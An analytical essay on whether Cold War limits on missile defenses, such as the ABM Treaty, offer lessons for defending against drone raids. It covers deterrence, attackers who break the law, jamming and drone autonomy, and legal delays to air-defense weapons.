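The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. It prohibited each country from defending its whole territory against long-range ballistic missiles. Each could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors per area. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area per country. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota but closed the defense site there in 1976, a few months after it became fully operational.

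The deliberately paradoxical logic was that a country would have good reason not to start a nuclear war if it remained vulnerable to retaliation. A country that could destroy most of its rival's missiles in a surprise attack and then shoot down the few that remained might be tempted to strike first in a crisis. Its rival, fearing this, might strike even earlier, or build more missiles to overwhelm the defense.

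People disagree about how well the treaty worked. Both countries added thousands of nuclear warheads after 1972, so it didn't stop the race in offensive weapons, though its supporters argue that the race would otherwise have been worse. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw, because it wanted defenses against smaller powers such as North Korea, and the treaty ended in June 2002. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defenses and blamed the American withdrawal for them. This is some evidence for the treaty's logic, although Russia may have wanted the weapons anyway.

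The argument applies poorly to drone raids. It depends on damage so terrible that neither side will risk it, and a Shahed carries only about 40 kilograms of explosive. Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other with drones for years, and neither has deterred the other. If Ukraine gave up its interceptors, Russia would have at least as much reason to attack, and more people would die.

Verification would also be much harder, because satellites cannot count interceptor drones in a warehouse the way they could count the large radars and fixed launchers of the 1970s. Even at the height of the Cold War, the treaty did not restrict defenses against aircraft. The Soviet Union kept thousands of anti-aircraft missiles and only had to avoid giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles.

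The strongest argument for limiting defenses is that a state may strike first if it expects to survive the reply. A government that can stop 99% of incoming drones risks less by bombing the country that would launch them. Limiting its defenses might make it more cautious, but it would also leave its civilians less protected, and any state that expects to be attacked would refuse the limits.

The same logic supports defending nuclear forces against drones. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine used small drones launched from trucks to hit strategic bombers at Russian air bases. A nuclear power that fears losing its bombers this way may put them on higher alert or consider using them early. Guns and interceptors around the bases reduce that pressure without protecting any city from retaliation. The ABM Treaty originally allowed each side to defend a missile field for much the same reason.

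### Whether attackers win by breaking the rules

Interception figures so far give little support to the fear, held by opponents of new limits, that defenders who obey the law will lose to attackers who don't. Ukraine's results worsened when Russia used faster drones, better antennas and routes close to the front, and when Patriot missiles ran short. Ukraine could have faced all of these problems against an attacker that obeyed every rule.

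Breaking the rules helps an attacker by giving it more targets. Suppose a country has 20 air-defense batteries and ten military sites. An attacker that strikes only those sites faces two batteries at each. If the attacker is also willing to bomb 30 power stations unlawfully, the defender has one battery for every two sites. CSIS found that nearly 70% of the drones and missiles that Saudi Arabia reported intercepting in the first three weeks of the 2026 war were heading for the oil-rich Eastern Province or specific oil facilities. Some oil facilities may be lawful targets, so the figure doesn't measure how many attacks were illegal, but it shows how widely a defender may have to spread its air defenses.

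Allowing the defender to break the law too wouldn't solve this problem. The defender could jam signals over a crowded district regardless of the expected deaths, or fire shells without caring where they land, but most of the victims would be its own citizens. A future treaty would pose a harder problem if it limited automatic interceptors and the attacker stayed outside it. In the layered model, such a limit raises the number of drones that get through from 12 to 21. That is a serious disadvantage, but it depends on one operator being unable to approve interceptions fast enough, and adding a second operator could remove that bottleneck.

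The interception figures show that a defender bound by AP I is not helpless. We can't tell from them how many more drones it might stop under looser rules, because no real war lets us observe the same raid against a defender not bound by the law.

### Whether jamming leads to autonomous drones

Jamming gives attackers a reason to build drones that need no outside signal. Such drones can choose targets without a pilot and navigate by recognising the landscape instead of using satellites. The V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly find and strike a target by itself, is the kind of weapon one would expect jamming to encourage.

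But attackers have found several other ways to resist jamming. Anokhin attributes part of Russia's improvement in 2025 to antennas with 16 elements. Such an antenna compares the signal at each element and cancels signals from the direction of a jammer. With n elements it can in principle cancel signals from n − 1 directions, so the defender needs jammers on at least 16 bearings to overwhelm it. The drone still relies on satellites and hits only the coordinates that a person gave it.

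Russia has also fitted more of its drones with cameras and radio modems so that an operator can watch the flight and change its course. This gives people a larger role, and Anokhin suggests that the need for special equipment and trained operators may be limiting the number of launches. At the front, pilots avoid jamming by controlling drones through fiber-optic cables. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* notes that American forces tested such drones in January 2026 for places where signals are poor.

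Jamming and autonomy are most directly linked in small attack drones. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module that takes over from the pilot for roughly the last 500 metres, where jamming often cuts the pilot's link. The pilot picks the target first, so the drone isn't an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Letting the software pick the target would be a short step from there, and jamming at longer distances would encourage developers to take it.

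Jamming therefore seems to be one of several causes of growing autonomy. Another is the shortage of pilots, which would remain even without jamming. A law that discouraged jamming over cities would do little to slow the shift to autonomous attack drones, since armies jam most heavily along the front, where fewer civilians live. A treaty that limited autonomous attacks would do more to help defenders who use jamming, if attackers obeyed it, because drones would still need links that a defender can cut.

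### Whether the law has delayed any defense

The ABM Treaty restricted defenses against strategic missiles by banning the development and testing of sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems. In October 2001 the Pentagon postponed several tests in which its radars would have tracked missiles, because they might have violated the treaty. But the treaty was intended to limit defenses, so it provides little evidence about the effect of rules meant to protect civilians.

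Peacetime rules on aviation, radio and police powers have also held back defenses. American police could not lawfully jam or shoot down drones until Congress gave them powers in December 2025, and the dispute over the laser near El Paso took two months to settle.

There is no well-known case of a state canceling an air-defense gun, missile, laser or interceptor because it failed an Article 36 review, the legal review of new weapons under international humanitarian law. This is only weak evidence that no such weapon has been blocked, because few states publish their reviews, and a design that lawyers rejected early might never become public. An army might also drop a weapon partly for legal reasons and mention only the cost.

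Governments and auditors mostly give technical or administrative reasons for delays. In 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon had working laser prototypes but struggled to turn them into programs that buy weapons in quantity. Defense One described the difficulty of making lasers powerful enough for fast targets, and bureaucratic problems with the Navy's cost estimates. In March 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported that Israel's Iron Beam had yet to make a significant difference to drone intrusions, months after the first delivery.

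Concern for bystanders has changed the ammunition of at least one air-defense weapon without preventing its use. At sea, the Phalanx gun fires solid tungsten rounds, which fall into the water if they miss. When the US Army brought the gun ashore in Iraq, it used explosive shells that destroy themselves in the air, so that fewer would land on people.

Ukraine, the country with the most urgent need for air defense, has kept automating its air defenses while bound by AP I. In early November 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in a headline that private air-defense groups had destroyed more than 60 targets using automated turrets. The ministry's list of needs that month focused on getting more interceptors to stop ballistic missiles.
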